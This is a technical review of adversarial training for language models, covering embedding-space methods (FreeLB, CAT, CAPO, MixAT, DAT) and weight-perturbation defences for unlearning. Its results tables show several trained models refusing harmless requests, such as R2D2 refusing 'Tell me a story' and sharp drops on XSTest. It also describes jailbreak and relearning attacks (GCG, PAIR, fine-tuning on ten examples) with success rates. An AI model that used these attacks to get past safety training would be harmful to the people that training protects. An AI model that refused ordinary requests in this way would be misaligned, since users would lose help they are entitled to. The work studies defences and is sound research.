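An attacker can change pixel values slightly but can't change text by such small amounts, so adversarial training of language models must either search slowly over words or perturb something other than the text. In 2024, researchers cut the computation needed for each training attack by a factor of over a hundred by perturbing the vectors that represent words. In tests in 2025 and 2026, models trained this way still failed on reworded requests. Researchers have also used weight perturbation to make safety training harder to undo, with mixed results.

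### Words have no small changes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one. The gradient gives how the loss would change if an embedding moved slightly. But the moved embedding almost never matches a token, so an attacker who can only type text cannot make this change.

Attacks on text therefore have to search. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from 2023, is a jailbreak, an attack that tries to make a model answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. It appends a string of tokens to the request and improves that string by replacing tokens. GCG uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, but it has to run the model on hundreds of candidates to find the best.

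### FreeLB

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) avoids the search by perturbing the embeddings directly. Like Free adversarial training, it reuses gradients, but it averages the weight gradients from all K attack steps and updates the weights once at the end. This takes K passes, compared with K + 1 for PGD training, and the network learns from every intermediate perturbation.

The main aim in language models was to improve accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy on images but tends to raise it on language tasks. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of seven RoBERTa-large models trained with FreeLB scored 88.8, compared with 88.5 for RoBERTa.

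Part of the gain depended on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. If the switched-off units change between attack steps, each step attacks a slightly different network. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large scored 85.6% without FreeLB, 87.1% with it, and 88.1% with FreeLB when the same units stayed off at every attack step.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in the embedding space. They argued that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only change words. This is true only if the permitted region contains the embeddings of the replacement words, and a small region may contain none of them. An appended string or a reworded sentence also changes the number of tokens, which no perturbation of the original embeddings can do.

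### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied embedding perturbations to jailbreaks. Their method, CAT, takes a harmful request x, a harmful answer y_h and a refusal y_s. Ten gradient steps find the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, with each token's embedding limited to a small ball around its original position. The weights then minimise

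$$-\log p_\theta(y_s \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains on ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u), because without it a model can minimise the loss by refusing everything.

The second term has no lower limit, since log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it fell too far. They therefore cut the gradient of each of the first two terms to a thousandth once that term fell below a threshold. The printed formula instead makes this cut above the threshold, so anyone reimplementing CAT should follow the written description.

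A second version, CAPO, does not need ordinary conversations. It measures the factor by which training has raised the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer, relative to the original model's odds on the unperturbed request. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithm of this factor and a target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.25 the target is 2, which means multiplying the odds by about 7.4, and raising them further increases the loss.

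The baseline for compute was R2D2, a method introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024 that trains on GCG strings. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes per attacked example, and CAT needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 299 times fewer passes over a whole run for CAPO than for R2D2, and their totals imply about 700 times fewer for CAT. Part of CAT's reduction comes from shorter training, since it attacked about 6,200 examples and R2D2 attacked 64,000.

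The saving in GPU time may be much smaller. In *MixAT* (2025), a follow-up discussed below, CAT took about 13 GPU-hours on Zephyr-7B, roughly a tenth of the 128 that R2D2's developers reported. Most of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less time than backward passes and can run in large batches.

### Robustness and usefulness by model

The 2024 tests used 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The AutoDAN and PAIR attacks produce readable jailbreaks. PAIR does this by having a second language model rewrite the request. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and the column after it gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

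| Model | Training | MMLU | Harmless answered | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | original | 69.4 | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3 | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | original | 38.9 | 100 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 38.3 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 37.5 | 100 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
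| Mistral-7B | original | 54.3 | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | original | 60.3 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 56.7 | 99 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama-2-7B | original | 43.2 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 43.0 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's table labels the Zephyr CAT row as CAPO, but its text and settings point to CAT.)

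CAT worked well against GCG on every model but much less reliably against PAIR. The claim of 100% robustness refers to Phi-3-Mini with CAPO. Zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. An attack that filled the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded 17.5% of the time.

R2D2's low score on harmless requests came from its training data, in which the harmful requests were mostly commands. The model refused "Tell me a story" but accepted the same request phrased as a polite question. CAT reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the Zephyr models 5,700 MMLU questions as chat messages, the R2D2 model refused 308, the CAT model 217 and the original none.

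They also tried a single attack step on Gemma-2B with CAPO. GCG's success fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, though MMLU also fell slightly more. Training without any attack lowered GCG's success by only 2.5 points, so the perturbation matters. But GCG was the only attack tested on the one-step model, which isn't enough to rule out the catastrophic overfitting seen in image networks.

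### From embeddings to text

Xhonneux and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggested using the embedding loss as a proxy for the GCG loss. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed the correlation from only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why embedding perturbations help against text attacks. It also proposes adding a regulariser, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

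CAT did worse in broader tests. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues tried each request plainly and with six text attacks, and counted it as broken if any attempt succeeded. CAT left 67.5% of requests broken on Zephyr-7B, 82.5% on Llama3-8B, 92.5% on Qwen2.5-14B and 82.5% on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen2.5-14B, GCG succeeded on only 5% of requests, but PAIR succeeded on 72.5%. PAIR also succeeded on 42.5% of requests to the released Zephyr CAT model, for which Xhonneux and colleagues had measured 10%.

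In about half of the training batches, MixAT rewords each harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. This lowered the four figures to 15%, 25%, 15% and 7.5%. MixAT took less time than CAT in total, but only because it trained for 300 steps instead of 760. On Zephyr, each MixAT step took about 50% longer than a CAT step. The trained models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, which checks for this, Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.2% of the harmless requests before training, 52.4% after CAT and 40.4% after MixAT.

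Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argued that the training requests were the weak point. Perturbing a few hundred requests protects the area around each, but people can phrase a request in countless other ways. They used a diffusion language model to generate natural-sounding prompts likely to lead to a given harmful answer. Their method, DAT, applies CAT to 1,600 such prompts. The table gives attack success on 100 requests:

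| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | original | 39 | 30 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | original | 92 | 45 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
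| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

In the MixAT paper, the version that also trains on GCG strings scored 15% and 5% on these two models, so adding one new attack changed the result completely. The same caution applies to DAT, which trains on the kind of prompt used in the hardest test. Hu and colleagues cite translation and past-tense rewording as known weaknesses, but this comparison included neither.

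Their ablation shows that the embedding attack still contributes. When Llama3-8B was trained on the generated prompts alone, new prompts of that kind succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. That attack never succeeded when training also included the embedding attack. More varied data also helped, as it does for images. Going from one generated prompt per harmful behaviour to 16 cut the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%.

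### Perturbing weights to resist fine-tuning

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can attack its weights instead of its inputs. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples raised attack success above 90%. Unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, is also vulnerable to fine-tuning. In a relearning attack, brief fine-tuning on a few of the removed examples restores much of the rest.

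Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, built this attacker into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss ℓ_r is low when it keeps the rest. The method finds and uses the harmful shift δ as AWP does, but it does not perturb the inputs, and it sets one limit on δ for the whole model instead of one per layer. The larger difference is that δ here represents a change an attacker will really make to the weights. Nobody attacks the weights of an AWP network, where the shift is only a means to better robustness on new images.

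For a small ρ, the inner maximum is roughly ℓ_f + ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖. The second term is a gradient penalty like those of 2017 and 2018, but with the gradient taken over weights instead of pixels. The slopes of the loss and the penalty can cancel without either being zero, so training need not drive the curvature along the gradient to zero, as Fan and colleagues inferred it does.

The radius is also tiny, at ρ = 0.01 for a model with about seven billion weights. If a fine-tuning step moved every weight by 10⁻⁵, its length would be about 0.8, or 80 times ρ. The objective therefore provides little direct information about the region a relearning attack reaches, and the evidence for it is experimental.

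They tested Zephyr-7B-beta on questions about hazardous biology from a benchmark called WMDP. The base method was NPO (negative preference optimisation), which treats the examples to forget as dispreferred answers. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, where lower is better and guessing gives 25%:

| Unlearning | MMLU | No attack | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
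|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| + SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| + random weight noise | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| + curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| + weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

SAM gave the best protection against every attack, but it mostly slowed relearning rather than preventing it. Accuracy still more than doubled with 60 examples. Weight averaging came within a point of SAM against the weakest attack and left the model with better general knowledge, but it fell well behind when the attacker trained for three epochs. Random noise also helped, although it made hardly any difference in AWP's image experiments.

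### Flat is not the same as safe

Later methods apply the idea to refusals. *Antibody* (2026) looks for weights at which the loss on harmful answers is flat and, among those, for the ones with the best safety behaviour. On a flat surface, an attacker's gradients are small and fine-tuning makes slow progress. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) takes a simulated harmful step and measures how much the harmful gradient changes:

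$$g = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h)$$

Here g_s is the gradient of the safety loss, g_h is the gradient of the harmful loss at the current weights, and g̃_h is the gradient of the harmful loss after the step. For a short step, the bracketed term points along the gradient of ‖g_h‖, so this is again close to a gradient penalty.

The penalty can push the model towards harmful answers. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss on harmful answers is 2θ². At θ = 1 the gradient is 4, and after a step of 0.1 towards harmful answers it is 3.6. The difference is positive, so the update lowers θ towards zero, where the loss is flat because the model readily gives harmful answers. The safety gradient has to be strong enough to outweigh this effect.

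*Panacea* (2025) adds its perturbation after fine-tuning to restore lost safety. On four fine-tuning tasks, it lowered the harmfulness score by 4.3% to 24.2%, with little effect on task performance.

### Later tests of sharpness-aware unlearning

Evidence from image models is positive but uneven. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) retrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 images they had unlearned. A SAM variant reduced how much the networks relearned in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 0.1 to over 6 points, and slightly increased it in the other.

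The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that NPO with SAM matches a meta-learning defence that needs much more computation. But *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that SAM's benefit was small and inconsistent across settings, and that it often reduced general ability. It got better results by changing which parts of the model's internal representations unlearning acts on. Its main experiments build on unlearning losses other than NPO, so they limit how widely Fan and colleagues' conclusion applies without directly contradicting their figures.

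*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) found a more serious problem on MUSE-Books, a benchmark for removing passages from the Harry Potter books. After 50 steps of relearning, a model trained with NPO and SAM fell from about 32.8 to 8.7 on a test of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Fan and colleagues had used the same benchmark and counted low recall of the removed passages after relearning as robustness. But a damaged model also recalls little, so this measure cannot distinguish lasting unlearning from general damage unless retained knowledge is tested after the attack too.
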